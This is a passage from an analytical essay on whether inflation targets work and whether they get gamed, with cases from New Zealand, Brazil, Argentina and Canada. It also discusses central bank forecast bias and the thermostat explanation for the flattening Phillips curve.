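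effect = actual inflation − (w₁ × inflation in country 1 + w₂ × inflation in country 2 + …)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. To test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, researchers pretend that each comparison country adopted a target on the same date and check how often these imaginary adoptions give an equally large gap.

Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani also used this method and found that targeting significantly lowered inflation in only 6 of 23 cases. Duncan and colleagues also kept 23 countries, after dropping 16 for which no mix of other countries fitted well enough, including New Zealand, Israel, Brazil and Mexico. Eight of the 23 showed a significant change over the first five years or the whole period. In Japan, one of the eight, inflation rose, as the Bank of Japan had wanted after years of falling prices. Over the first five years, inflation was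 2.1 percentage points lower in Canada than in its synthetic twin, and 2.8 points lower in Britain.

Eight is more than we would expect by chance, but not by a huge margin. A result counted as significant if it passed a one-sided test at the 10% level, so about two of 23 countries would pass in any one period even if targeting did nothing. Testing more than one period created more chances for false positives.

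The averages differ sharply between richer and poorer countries, a pattern that is fairly consistent across the literature. Duncan and colleagues compare their results with estimates by Ball and Sheridan, Vega and Winkelried (2005), Lin and Ye (2007 and 2009), and de Mendonça and de Guimarães e Souza (2012), who used various methods and samples.

| Study | Effect in advanced economies | Effect in emerging and developing economies |
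|---|---|---|
| Ball and Sheridan | −0.55 points, not significant | not studied |
| Vega and Winkelried | up to −2.8 points | up to −4.9 points |
| Lin and Ye | −0.17 points | −2.97 points |
| de Mendonça and de Guimarães e Souza | close to zero | about −5 points |
| Duncan and colleagues | +0.04 points | −3.84 points |

One possible explanation is that rich countries already had other ways of keeping inflation low, and poorer countries gained more from a public commitment. But the way Duncan and colleagues calculated the larger effects is also a problem. To get a better fit, they subtracted each country's average inflation before adoption and matched only the movements around that average. This assumes that the old difference in inflation levels would have lasted without a target.

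Suppose a country averaged 20% inflation before adoption and its comparison mix averaged 8%. Inflation in the mix then falls 3 points, to 5%. The method assumes that without a target, the adopter's inflation would also have fallen 3 points, to 17%. If it actually falls to 4%, the method attributes the 13-point difference to targeting. Some of that decline might well have happened anyway, which is Ball and Sheridan's objection again. The estimate for Poland in 2021–22 is especially hard to believe, since it implies that inflation would have been about 15 points higher without a target adopted well over a decade earlier. The average for poorer countries is probably too large as well.

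Duncan and colleagues make a better case for a different benefit. A country that has already brought inflation down may adopt a target to keep it there, so they also measured how far inflation strayed from the target. Their statistic is

The measure takes the typical distance of actual inflation from the target, subtracts the typical distance of synthetic inflation from the target, and divides the result by how badly the mix fitted before adoption.

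A negative number means that the country stayed closer to its target than its synthetic twin did. The improvement was significant in 11 of the 23 countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Chile and Poland, but not in Canada. This measure matches the aim of inflation targeting better than average inflation does. But the test somewhat favours inflation targeting, because the countries that make up the twin were not aiming at the adopter's target, and because a twin with implausibly high inflation will also be implausibly far from that target.

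They found less evidence that targets protect a country in a crisis. During the commodity boom and financial crisis of 2007–09, targeting did not detectably lower inflation in the advanced economies, while 5 of the 12 emerging and developing economies with targets at the time did better than their twins. After Iceland's banks failed and its currency collapsed, its inflation was about 7.5 points higher than its twin's.

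The published studies may be a biased selection, because researchers who find an effect generally have an easier time getting published. Duncan and colleagues report that Balima and colleagues (2020) combined the results of many studies, corrected for this bias, and still found that targeting went with lower inflation. But the correction only accounts for missing studies. If many of the published ones neglected regression to the mean, their average has the same flaw.

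### What counts as not targeting

The results of all these studies depend on which countries are in the comparison group, and many of those countries also wanted low inflation. Duncan and colleagues count euro area members as countries without an inflation target because they have no currency of their own, but the ECB pursues its own definition of price stability in much the same way as a targeting bank. If synthetic Sweden consists partly of euro members, an effect near zero means that having a Swedish target was about as good as sharing the ECB's. It is only weak evidence about how Sweden would have done with no target at all.

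The same issue affects the most direct comparison for the recent surge. *Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge* (Imam and Poghosyan, 2025) compared 33 countries that officially target inflation with 37 that do not, from 2019 to 2024. All the targeters had adopted the regime by 2015, so none did so in response to the surge. Average inflation peaked at roughly 9% in both groups. Inflation was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the targeting countries throughout the period, but this could reflect lasting differences between the countries, so Imam and Poghosyan also compared each country's inflation with its own average. On that basis, inflation rose by similar amounts in both groups in 2022 and fell somewhat faster in the countries without targets in 2023.

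Central banks with inflation targets raised interest rates by more than those without, but did not get better results. Economic growth slowed by a similar amount in both groups. Legal independence, which many central banks gained at about the same time as their targets, did not help either, since inflation at first rose more in countries with more legally independent central banks.

The authors left out Turkey, Ghana, Guatemala, Moldova and Uganda, which officially target inflation but had inflation above 10% before the shock, reasoning that these countries might not really have been targeting it. That is reasonable for studying the surge, but it removes some of the regime's worst failures from the sample. Duncan and colleagues also dropped four of the five (all but Guatemala), in their case for poor fit. So these two studies are better evidence about countries that practised inflation targeting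 successfully than about all the countries that announced it.

Sinyakov and colleagues object that the countries without targets did not really follow a different policy. According to their central banks' websites, 22 of the 37, including the United States and Switzerland, have price stability as an official objective. They also raised interest rates in response to inflation, as targeters did. Their rates were lower than the targeters' in 2022–24, but had been higher by about the same amount in 2019–21, so part of the targeters' more aggressive response may have been catching up.

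This explanation of the similar outcomes seems largely right, and currency pegs support it. At least 19 of the countries without targets fix their exchange rates, and a country that ties its currency to the dollar or the euro imports much of the policy of a central bank that aims for inflation of about 2%. Some governments also controlled prices directly, which can keep measured inflation down for a while.

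But Sinyakov and colleagues go too far when they say that a country's response to rising inflation decides whether it is a targeter. Under that definition, any central bank that fights inflation effectively counts as evidence for targeting, so no comparison could count against it. An official objective of price stability is also a much weaker commitment than a published number with a penalty for missing it. Imam and Poghosyan got similar results when they counted the United States, Switzerland and Singapore as targeters, though this reclassifies only 3 of the 37 countries.

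A formal target therefore does not seem to add much in a country whose central bank is already serious about low inflation. But the results for poorer countries suggest that a target sometimes helps a central bank become serious in the first place.

### Whether people believed the target

Targeting is supposed to work partly by anchoring expectations, so that people's long-run forecasts of inflation stay near the target even when current inflation is far from it. One kind of evidence suggests that this worked very well. Imam and Poghosyan found that after the start of 2022, inflation in the targeting countries rose by 3.1 percentage points on average, while forecasts for a year ahead rose by only 1.2 points. Forecasts for two, five and ten years ahead barely moved. Lipińska and colleagues likewise conclude that longer-term expectations stayed anchored overall, and Tannenbaum thought they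 were still well anchored in 2026, when inflation was above target in most major markets.

This evidence is limited for two reasons. First, forecasts were just as steady in the countries without targets, where actual inflation rose by 2.8 points and forecasts for a year ahead by 1.1. Second, the forecasts come from professional economists, who have very little to go on when predicting inflation in 2032 and may simply write down the official target. Households and firms, who set wages and prices, seem to behave differently. Imam and Poghosyan cite work by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2025) showing that both groups adjusted their beliefs to the inflation they saw around them and paid less attention to what central banks told them.

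How people set wages and prices is better evidence of whether they believe in the target than forecasts are, and the energy shock of 2026 is providing some of that evidence. If British workers and firms had stopped believing in the 2% target, they should by now be asking for larger pay rises and charging higher prices to protect themselves. The Bank of England had found few signs of this by November 2026, but it was not confident that this would last, because wage growth had stopped falling and five years of high inflation may have made people quicker to respond to a new shock.

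### Countries that gave up their targets

Governments can abandon an inflation target whenever they like, but few have. Duncan and colleagues count more than forty adopters since 1989 and name five that later left: Spain, Finland, Slovakia, Albania and Argentina. Spain, Finland and Slovakia gave up their targets to join the euro, which replaced a national commitment to low inflation with a shared one, so their exits are very little evidence of whether the targets were working.

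Argentina had an inflation target for less than three years before switching to another arrangement, which shows that a government can announce a target without being able to keep it. Countries that can't control inflation tend to abandon inflation targeting or drop out of the studies, so those that remain make targeting look more reliable than it would be for a country picked at random.

Canada has gone furthest in reviewing its target at regular intervals. On 5 November 2026, its government and central bank agreed to keep 2% at the core of the bank's mandate (The Canadian Press, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*, 2026). The Bank of Canada's *2027-2031 Monetary Policy Framework* (2026) covers the next five years. The bank called the previous five years the biggest test of the framework and thought it had performed well, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Canada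 renews inflation target under five-year framework* (2026). Tiff Macklem, the bank's governor, had earlier called flexible inflation targeting "more successful and more durable than anything that came before", Investment Executive reported.

The claim about durability is easy to accept, because Canada's money targets lasted seven years and its inflation target is now 35 years old. But the renewal was a weak test of the 2% figure. investingLive reported that Macklem had said in December 2025 that the review would not reconsider the target. A target can last for decades because it works well, or because changing it while inflation is too high would look like giving up.

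### How much causal credit the counterexample needs

Economists disagree mostly about whether inflation targeting lowered inflation. The argument against the universal gaming claim requires only that the inflation figure stayed a sound measure while people used it to judge central bankers. That could be true even if Ball and Sheridan are right that inflation would have fallen just as far without targets.

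But inflation targeting is a counterexample only if the target affected what central bankers did. If they would have set exactly the same interest rates without it, it put them under no pressure, and we would not expect anyone to corrupt the number. Two findings suggest that central bankers were trying to hit the target. Central banks with targets raised rates by more than others in 2022, though part of that was catching up, and nearly half of the countries that Duncan and colleagues studied kept inflation closer to the target than their synthetic twins did.

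Years of high inflation are the better test of whether governments distort the index. Central bankers and finance ministers have little to gain from a misleading figure when inflation is near 2%, but they had a great deal to gain in 2022, when they were missing their targets by more than at any time since inflation targeting began and voters were angry about prices. Yet official inflation in targeting countries rose to about 9% on average, which would not have happened if governments had been able and willing to make the index show whatever suited them. This is good evidence against wholesale corruption of the measure in those countries, but it doesn't rule out smaller distortions. For example, a government could hold down the price of fuel or put pressure on its statisticians, so that the index shows 9% when the true figure is 10%.

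## Attempts to game the inflation number or the target

Someone who wants to look successful against an inflation target without controlling inflation has at least five options:

- falsify the index, by publishing a lower figure than the prices collected in shops would give;
- push down some of the prices in the index, for example by making a state oil company sell petrol cheaply;
- choose a flattering measure that leaves out whatever has risen most;
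- move the target or its deadline;
- publish forecasts in which inflation always returns to target, so that policy seems to be on course however high inflation is now.

Falsifying the index is always dishonest, but the other four can be innocent. A central bank may have good reasons to ignore an oil shock, and a government may have good reasons to cut a fuel tax. Whether they are gaming the target depends largely on their motives, which outsiders have to infer. A new measure announced just before a deadline is more suspicious than one chosen years ahead. Another clue is whether people keep using their chosen method when it makes them look bad.

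### How New Zealand's central bank calculated its own results

In the early 1990s the Reserve Bank of New Zealand calculated the inflation figure that decided whether it had met its target. In April 1990 it published a path towards the 0 to 2% range, beginning with 3 to 5% by that December. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and oil prices jumped. In October the Bank announced that the December range would apply to inflation without oil prices, and that future targets would apply to underlying inflation, which leaves out shocks judged temporary or outside the Bank's control. The Bank did not need the exclusion to meet its December target, because inflation with oil included was 4.9% in the year to December, just inside the original range, according to the New York Fed's study, *Part IV. New Zealand*.

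The decision was sensible policy, although the timing looks bad. A central bank cannot increase the supply of oil, so it could offset a jump in petrol prices only by pushing other prices down, which would put people out of work. The first PTA had already listed import prices as grounds for reopening the target, although the governor and the minister were supposed to do this together. The Bank had also tightened policy in August, after a government budget that it considered too loose, so it was not relying only on a change of definition.

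The Bank never wrote down a complete definition of underlying inflation. In August 1991 it called the full CPI "the basic yardstick" for judging its performance, but explained that calculating underlying inflation was partly a matter of judgement because nobody could list all the relevant shocks in advance. It excluded interest costs by using a series from Statistics New Zealand, the official statistics agency, and made the other exclusions itself. It removed changes in indirect taxes and government charges when they moved the CPI by at least a quarter of a percentage point within a year. It also removed oil prices in 1990–91 and 1994, and timber prices in 1993–94.

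The choice of which prices to count can decide whether a central bank meets its target. If petrol makes up 4% of the basket and its price rises 25%, it adds one percentage point to inflation. A bank with a 2% ceiling and inflation of 2.8% would miss its target, but excluding petrol would lower the figure to 1.8% and put the bank within it. *Part IV. New Zealand* objected that letting New Zealand's central bank define its own measure "undermines the seeming impartiality of the mechanism" for holding it accountable.

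The exclusions did not always lower the figure. At the end of 1991, underlying inflation was 1.7% and headline inflation was 1.0%. The Bank's range for that date was 2.5 to 4.5%, so the higher figure made the Bank's undershoot look smaller and isn't quite evidence of honesty.

The Bank faced a better test in 1995, when headline inflation reached 4.6% by the second quarter, mainly because higher interest rates had made mortgages more expensive. Underlying inflation was 2.2%, just above the ceiling. The Bank could probably have excluded the weather-driven rise in fruit and vegetable prices from the underlying figure too, since it had been excluding timber prices only a year or so earlier. Instead it warned in May that underlying inflation would breach the ceiling, and then published the 2.2%. Don Brash, the governor, took "full responsibility" but did not resign, and the finance minister backed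 him. Underlying inflation went above the ceiling again in 1996, and the Bank reported that too.

The Bank had the opportunity to game its target but seems mostly not to have done so. A bank willing to manipulate its measure of inflation would hardly have reported 2.2%, 0.2 points above the target, when the minister could have its governor removed for missing it. It is possible, though, that the Bank had already lowered the 2.2% from a higher figure.

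In 2018 McDermott and Williams acknowledged that the Bank had found it increasingly hard to decide which items to exclude from underlying inflation. They wrote that it had been open to the charge that it could manipulate the calculation, though it never received much criticism of this kind. One likely reason is that newspapers regularly printed headline and underlying inflation together, so anyone could see how much the Bank had taken out.

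### Moving the target

New Zealand has changed its target more often than most countries that have one, as McDermott and Williams acknowledge. The most suspicious change came in 1996. On 16 October, four days after an election, new figures showed underlying inflation at 2.3%, above the 2% ceiling. On 18 October the finance minister, William Birch, said that the target was open to negotiation with New Zealand First, whose support his party needed. In December the new coalition raised the ceiling to 3%, which put the 2.3% figure within the target. One business columnist had already complained that the targets were not credible because politicians could change them at any time.

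There were respectable reasons for a wider range. The interest rates needed to keep inflation inside such a narrow band had pushed up the currency and hurt exporters, and private economists had joined the opposition parties in asking for a change well before the election. But the coalition also raised the midpoint from 1% to 1.5%, which a concern about volatile interest rates doesn't explain. Labour had proposed a range of −1 to 3%, which would have kept the midpoint at 1%.

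Moving the target is less insidious than manipulating the figures because everyone can see it happen. It also leaves the CPI unchanged, so anyone can still compare inflation with the old range. But if a government raises the ceiling whenever inflation exceeds it, the central bank can never fail, and the target no longer constrains it.

High inflation since 2021 has given governments a much stronger temptation to raise their inflation targets than Birch had, but New Zealand and Canada have not changed theirs.

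A government can also loosen a target by being vague about when the central bank has to meet it. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand took the "medium term" in its 2002 agreement to mean that inflation should settle comfortably inside the range in the second half of a three-year horizon. This made calculating exclusions less important, since a central bank with three years can wait for an oil shock to pass. But it also made it harder to say in any particular quarter that the Bank had failed, and critics had to rely more on the Bank's forecasts.

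### Governments that interfered with the index or its prices

Argentina is the standard example of a falsified price index. In July 2008, a column in the Brazilian newspaper O Globo (2008) mentioned in passing, as if readers already knew, that Argentina was manipulating prices by interfering with Indec, its statistics institute. The case shows that a government can corrupt an official price index, but an inflation target can't have been the reason, because Argentina adopted one only in 2016. Governments have enough motive to falsify the index without a target because low inflation is popular.

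The columnist's main complaint was about Brazil, which did have a target. Jet fuel had risen 36% in 12 months and heavy fuel oil 54%, but the government was using Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, to delay price increases for the fuels that households buy. The columnist called this repressed inflation and thought it less bad than what Argentina was doing.

Brazil did the same thing on a larger scale during President Dilma Rousseff's first term, from 2011 to 2014. Its target was 4.5%, plus or minus two percentage points. If inflation ended the year outside that range, the head of the central bank had to publish an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. According to the IMF (2015), inflation ended those four years at 6.5%, 5.8%, 5.9% and 6.4%, well above the target each time but never above the 6.5% ceiling. Only the December figure counted. In November 2014 inflation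 had been above the ceiling for four months in a row, the news agency ANBA reported, but it finished the year at 6.41%, so the central bank did not have to write a letter.

Brazil's government kept inflation down partly through administered prices, which it sets or strongly influences. These made up about a quarter of the index. Barrionuevo (2015), in *A formação distorcida de preços administrados na experiência brasileira recente*, notes that a government can fix such prices directly when it is the controlling shareholder of a monopoly. Brazil's government held wholesale fuel prices steady to control inflation, according to MercoPress (2014), and from January to September 2014 petrol cost an average of 17.3% more on international markets than in Brazil. *Impact of fuel prices contention in Brazil and pricing mechanisms options* estimates that Petrobras, which had to meet rising demand at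 the lower price, lost 98 billion reais of income between 2011 and 2014.

Petrobras did sometimes raise its prices. On 22 June 2012 it announced a 7.83% increase in the refinery price of petrol, and the government cut a fuel levy to zero at the same time. The aim was to contain inflation and stimulate consumption, according to Economia em Foco's *Os efeitos da eliminação da alíquota da CIDE-combustíveis* (2012). Petrobras got some relief, and drivers saw little or none of the increase. But the government lost the revenue from the levy, which in 2011 had paid for 31% of investment in transport infrastructure.

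Azevedo and Serigati (2015), in *Preços administrados e discricionariedade do Executivo*, conclude that the government used administered prices to help meet the inflation target. They found that prices strayed further from their normal course the more weight they had in the index, as we would expect if the government were trying to move the index with as little intervention as possible. The deviations also followed the electoral cycle, which is consistent with trying to please voters.

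This evidence is suggestive, but it does not settle the motive. An item's weight in a consumer price index reflects how much households spend on it, so a government that cared only about votes would also hold down the prices of the most heavily weighted items, even without a target. New Zealand's government froze prices in 1982, years before it had an inflation target. The safest conclusion is that Brazil's government would have been tempted to hold down prices anyway, and that it could judge from the 6.5% ceiling how much restraint it needed.

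### What happened to Brazil's index afterwards

When Brazil finally missed its inflation target, Banco Central do Brasil gave the figures in the open letter it had to write, *Aviso 1/2016−BCB* (2016).

| Price increases over the year | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All consumer prices | 6.41% | 10.67% |
| Administered prices | 5.32% | 18.07% |
| Other prices | 6.72% | 8.51% |

If administered prices had risen as fast as other prices in 2014, overall inflation would have been 6.72%. Restraining them lowered inflation by only about 0.3 points that year, but that was enough to keep it from exceeding the ceiling. This calculation is rough because it ignores how higher fuel prices would have raised other firms' costs and left households with less to spend on other things.

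At the start of 2015 the government began to raise the prices it had held down, as part of a plan to repair its finances. Consumer prices rose 3.83% in the first three months, which was 85% of the target for the whole year. Administered prices rose 8.45% in that quarter, and household electricity accounted for more than half of the increase. The central bank estimated that administered prices contributed 4.21 percentage points to inflation over the whole year, not counting the increases that firms passed on to their customers.

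This was partly a correction of earlier restraint, but the price of a dollar in reais also rose 47% during 2015, which made imported fuel more expensive, and the IMF mentions a drought. Still, over 2014 and 2015 together, administered prices rose about 24% and other prices about 16%, so earlier restraint had clearly held administered prices down a lot.

Holding down prices is a hard way to keep meeting an inflation target because inflation is a rate of change. If a government holds the price of petrol 10% below its normal level, inflation is lower in the year when the gap opens, but not in later years. To keep lowering inflation, it has to widen the gap every year. If administered prices are 24% of the index and the government wants inflation to be one point lower than it would otherwise be, those prices have to rise about 4.2 points more slowly than normal every year. After four years they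 are roughly 16% too low. Returning them to normal in a single year means raising them by about 19% on top of their usual increase, which adds about 4.5 points to inflation. That increase may come under a later government or, as it did for Rousseff, in the same president's second term.

Drivers did pay the low petrol prices that went into Brazil's index, so in one sense nobody had corrupted it. But the index had become a worse guide to how fast the cost of living was likely to rise, and part of the cost had moved to Petrobras's accounts and the road-building budget. None of this was well hidden, since anyone could compare petrol prices in Brazil with those abroad, and the statistics showed administered prices separately. In October 2016 Petrobras adopted a policy of following international prices and reviewing its own at least once a month, according to *Os Princípios e as Distorções da Política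 de Preços dos Combustíveis*.

The central bank's part in this is less clear. It did not set fuel prices, and it raised its interest rate substantially from April 2013. But in December 2014 it forecast that administered prices would rise just 6.2% in 2015, about a third of the actual increase. This was more likely an honest mistake than an attempt to hide what was coming, because private economists, who had no reason to flatter the government, expected only 7.6%. The IMF was also far too optimistic, forecasting in April 2015 that inflation would end the year at 7.0%.

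### Forecasts that always return to target

When a central bank targets its own forecast of inflation two years ahead, nobody can check the forecast against actual inflation until the two years are up, so a bank that is missing its target can always publish a forecast in which inflation returns to 2%.

Goodhart himself has investigated whether they do this. *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting* (Goodhart and Pradhan, 2025) compares the two-year forecasts of the Bank of England, the ECB and the Federal Reserve with what happened. An earlier version, *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting* (Goodhart and Pradhan, 2023), gives the details. The Bank of England's forecasts averaged 2.01% before the 2008 financial crisis and 2.00% from 2011 to 2019, after adjustment for a change of index. After 2020, the Federal Reserve's forecasts clustered even more tightly than before,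 around 2.1%, while actual inflation first fell sharply and then soared.

This looks damning, but an honest central bank would publish much the same numbers. Goodhart joined the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee in 1997 and soon decided that his job was to set interest rates so that inflation would be expected to return to target in about two years. If the forecast for that date was 2.5%, he should vote for higher rates until the forecast fell to the target. In symbols, the bank chooses an interest rate *r* so that

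forecast inflation in two years, given *r* = target.

The forecast is then almost a constant, whatever the state of the economy. This also makes its accuracy hard to judge. For the years before the financial crisis, Goodhart and Pradhan estimated

actual inflation = b × forecast + error

for the Bank of England and found that b was 1.04, very close to the ideal value of 1. On average, then, inflation came out where the Bank had expected. Yet the forecasts explained none of the ups and downs in inflation, because a constant can't explain variation. An honest bank and a dishonest one could both get this result.

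One way to tell them apart is to look for repeated errors in the same direction, which the central banks did make. In the decade before the pandemic, they tended to overestimate how well their policies would return inflation to target, and the ECB in particular kept forecasting a recovery in inflation that did not come. After the financial crisis, they underestimated inflation instead. Early in 2009, the Bank of England forecast inflation of 0.5% for two years later, and it turned out to be 3.6%. These errors largely cancelled out, which partly explains why the long-run averages look so good.

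Goodhart and Pradhan reject the idea that the forecasts were "fake news", deliberately biased to reassure the public. Hundreds of experts in many countries worked on them over several decades, and they argue that someone would have told the press about any deception. Goodhart also knew from his time at the Bank that the process did not involve conscious deception. They mostly blame the forecast errors on an unwarranted belief that households and firms expected inflation to return to target. In the forecasting models, these expectations helped bring inflation back to target. Goodhart and Pradhan suspect that forecasts made in normal times would have been better if the banks had given the expectations no weight.

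The argument against a conspiracy is convincing. The Bank of England's gloomy forecasts in 2009 also support it, since a bank that wanted to look in control would not have predicted that it would miss its target by so much. But the argument does not rule out a milder bias. A forecaster who has to choose between two defensible assumptions could, without conspiring with anyone, pick the one they know the governor would rather present.

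Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks’ forecasts and their bias*, found some evidence of this milder bias. In countries with inflation targets, the forecasts prepared for the committees that set interest rates may be biased towards the target. Other inflation forecasts showed no clear evidence of this bias, which suggests that it comes from the forecasters' position and not just from the difficulty of forecasting inflation.

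They also built a model of committee members voting on altered forecasts. In the model, when expected inflation is already fairly near the target, altering the forecast makes the committee less likely to hit the target, even if the forecasters mean well, and inflation takes longer to return to it. For example, if staff honestly expect 2.6% inflation but show the committee 2.2%, members who would have voted to raise interest rates may vote to leave them unchanged. The problem is smaller in the model if members learn from experience how far to trust the forecasts.

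The Reserve Bank of New Zealand forecast inflation above the midpoint of its target, although always forecasting the midpoint would have been more flattering. Gaming the forecasts in this way would also have made them slightly more accurate. Croaking Cassandra's *inflation forecast errors* (2016) calculated a typical error of 1.29 percentage points for the Bank's two-year forecasts, compared with 1.22 points if it had forecast the midpoint every time.

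Central banks also use forecasts to communicate. For this reason, *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at BoE* warns that accuracy alone is not an adequate test of the Bank of England's forecasts. The forecasts also depend on assumptions, such as the path of interest rates. If the Bank assumes the interest rates that financial markets expect and forecasts inflation well below target, it may be hinting that markets expect too much tightening. This is legitimate, but it gives the Bank another reason to care about how a forecast looks.

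Some central bank forecasts probably lean towards the target, mostly because of honest but convenient beliefs. This isn't gaming in the usual sense, but it can do similar harm. Goodhart and Pradhan largely blame forecasting errors for the policy mistakes of 2021 and 2022.

### Who did the gaming

The worst offenders in these cases were ministers, who can hold down the price of petrol or rewrite the target, rather than the central bankers the target was supposed to judge. In Easton's hospital, by contrast, the staff are accountable for waiting times and also decide when a wait officially begins. New Zealand's central bank came closest to the position of the hospital staff when it calculated underlying inflation, but it reported its own failures.

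Brazil's government distorted the prices in its inflation index for several years, and if Azevedo and Serigati are right, it did so because of the target. It would therefore be wrong to describe inflation targets in general as immune to gaming, but countries like Canada remain counterexamples to the claim that every target gets gamed.

The damage in Brazil was temporary. The price increases the government had put off appeared in the same index in 2015, and the central bank had to write its letter after all. Canada's M1 never recovered in this way, and the Bank of Canada had to give it up.

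## Statistical relations that broke down while the target held

A statistical regularity can collapse under control, as Goodhart said in 1975, even if nobody falsifies a price index or holds down the price of petrol. A central bank can cause the collapse by doing its job well. Several relations between inflation and other variables have weakened since the 1990s, possibly for this reason. The weakening was mostly harmless, but it would probably have ruined one proposed version of inflation targeting.

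### The thermostat problem

In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees. Someone who recorded the weather, the fuel use and the room temperature all winter would find that the room temperature was not correlated with the weather or the fuel use. They might conclude that the furnace has no effect on the room temperature and switch it off to save money.

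Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of controlling the money supply, applied this comparison to the Federal Reserve in The Wall Street Journal's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003). Velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, and the Fed kept money growth down to 3.2% a year. Velocity then fell, and the Fed let money grow 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout. Anyone looking for the effect of money on prices would see money growth more than double and nothing happen, but in Friedman's view prices were stable because the Fed had offset the swings in velocity. (The Fed was setting a short-term interest rate at the time, so much of this may have happened without anyone there planning it in terms of money.)

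The same thing is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Let *x* be the inflation a country would have if its central bank kept policy neutral, neither stimulating nor restraining spending. It has a mean of 2% and a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2 points. The bank sees *x* coming and offsets a share *k* of its deviation from 2%. There is also a shock *e* that nobody can foresee, independent of *x*, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

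inflation = 2 + (1 − k)(x − 2) + e

If *x* is 5% and *k* is 0.9, the bank removes 2.7 of the 3 excess points, and inflation is 2.3% plus the unforeseen shock. The correlation between inflation and *x* is their covariance, 4(1 − k), divided by the product of their standard deviations, which simplifies to

correlation = 2(1 − k) / √(4(1 − k)² + 1)

| Share the bank offsets (k) | Correlation of inflation with x | Standard deviation of inflation |
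|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 2.24 points |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 points |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.02 points |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 point |
| 1.5 | −0.71 | 1.41 points |

The strong correlation between *x* and inflation disappears as the bank gets better at controlling inflation. Nobody has cheated, and the price index still measures what people pay. If the bank overreacts, as in the last row, the correlation returns with the opposite sign, so high values of *x* go with low inflation.

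A bank that makes the best use of what it knows should therefore find that nothing it knew in advance is correlated with its misses. Any remaining correlation is a sign that it has been responding too little or too much. But misreading a correlation of zero can be dangerous. If a new governor concludes from it that *x* is harmless and stops offsetting it, the standard deviation of inflation more than doubles.

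This fits Goodhart's 1975 wording, since the regularity collapsed when the bank used it for control. But it differs from the case of Canada's M1, where new kinds of bank account changed how much money people needed for a given amount of spending. In the example, *x* still affects inflation exactly as it did before, and the correlation would return as soon as the bank stopped acting. The thermostat example therefore doesn't support reading Goodhart's law as a claim that causes stop working once governments rely on them.

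### The flattening of the Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the relation between unemployment and inflation. When unemployment is low, firms compete for workers and customers have money to spend, so wages and prices tend to rise faster. Economists have relied on this relation for decades, but in many countries it seemed to weaken in the 1990s. *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) discusses research reporting that US inflation fell even as unemployment dropped below its long-run average of about 6% and then below 5%.

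Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro gave a thermostat explanation in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019). Tenreyro was then a member of the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates. In their model the Phillips curve never changes, but a sensible central bank makes it hard to see in the data. When demand is too strong, unemployment is too low and inflation too high, so the bank can correct both by raising interest rates. If it does this well, the data contain few traces of demand shocks. After a supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, reducing inflation would raise unemployment, so the bank usually accepts some extra inflation and some extra unemployment.

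Suppose the true curve is

inflation = 2 − 0.5 × (unemployment gap) + supply shock

where the unemployment gap is the difference between unemployment and the lowest rate the economy can sustain without rising inflation. A supply shock adds 2 points to inflation. Getting all the way back to 2% would take 4 extra points of unemployment, so the bank compromises on 2 extra points and inflation of 3%. Later a favourable shock of the same size arrives, and the bank lets unemployment fall 2 points below the sustainable rate while inflation drops to 1%. Someone who plots these two years will find that inflation was higher when unemployment was higher, with a slope of +0.5. The true slope is −0.5. The plot is really a picture of how the bank compromises.

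McLeay and Tenreyro compared American cities because the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country and can't use it to offset a boom confined to Seattle. They found a clear Phillips curve across cities, steeper than the one in national data. This is the best evidence for the thermostat explanation, which says that the national curve looks flat because monetary policy offsets national booms and slumps.

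Other economists think that something besides good policy flattened the curve:

- Jonathon Hazell and colleagues, in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (2022), used data from American states and found that the curve was already very flat in the early 1980s and has flattened only modestly since. They attribute most of the fall in inflation in those years to a change in what people expected inflation to be in the long run.
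- Firms may have let their profit margins absorb changes in costs instead of passing them on to customers. The research on the 1990s that Morris and Shin discuss favours this explanation.
- Foreign competition may have weakened the link between domestic spending and prices, as the Reinharts argued about the Federal Reserve's misses.

Both studies of regional data find that lower unemployment raises inflation, but they differ on how strong the effect was in the past. If Hazell and colleagues are right, the curve was flatter, so central banks had a weaker relationship to mask. Even so, good policy would weaken the national correlation further, however steep the curve is, so it probably explains at least part of the breakdown.

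Steadier expectations also fit Goodhart's 1975 remark, at least if the targets helped to produce them. Morris and Shin describe a study by Andrew Levin, Fabio Natalucci and Jeremy Piger that compared forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead with average inflation over the previous three years. It found no significant link in five countries with inflation targets (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and Britain), while in the United States and the euro area recent inflation still affected the forecasts. So in the countries with targets, recent inflation had stopped being a useful guide to forecasters' long-run expectations, as their central banks wanted.

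### The surge after 2021

If the thermostat explanation is right, the old relation should reappear when central banks stop offsetting strong demand. The United States came fairly close to testing this when the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, long after spending had recovered. Unemployment fell from more than 6% at the start of 2021 to 3.6% in June 2022, while inflation rose from 1.4% to 9.1%.

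Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argue instead in *It's Baaack* (2023) that the Phillips curve is nearly flat when plenty of people are looking for work but becomes steep when vacancies outnumber unemployed workers, as they did in 2022. On this view, the earlier data looked flat because the economy had spent decades on the flat part of the curve, and the thermostat explanation isn't needed.

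By June 2023 American inflation had fallen to 3.0% and unemployment was again 3.6%, a combination that a simple Phillips curve doesn't explain well. A bent curve can account for some of this, because firms cut vacancies without laying many people off. The end of the shortages is another explanation, and it fits the view of Lipińska and colleagues that most of the surge came from supply. The surge is only weak evidence for the thermostat, because shortages, an energy shock and unusually loose policy all arrived within about a year of each other, and national data from one episode can't separate their effects. The comparison across cities is much more informative.

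### Why a bank cannot steer by forecasts that assume it will succeed

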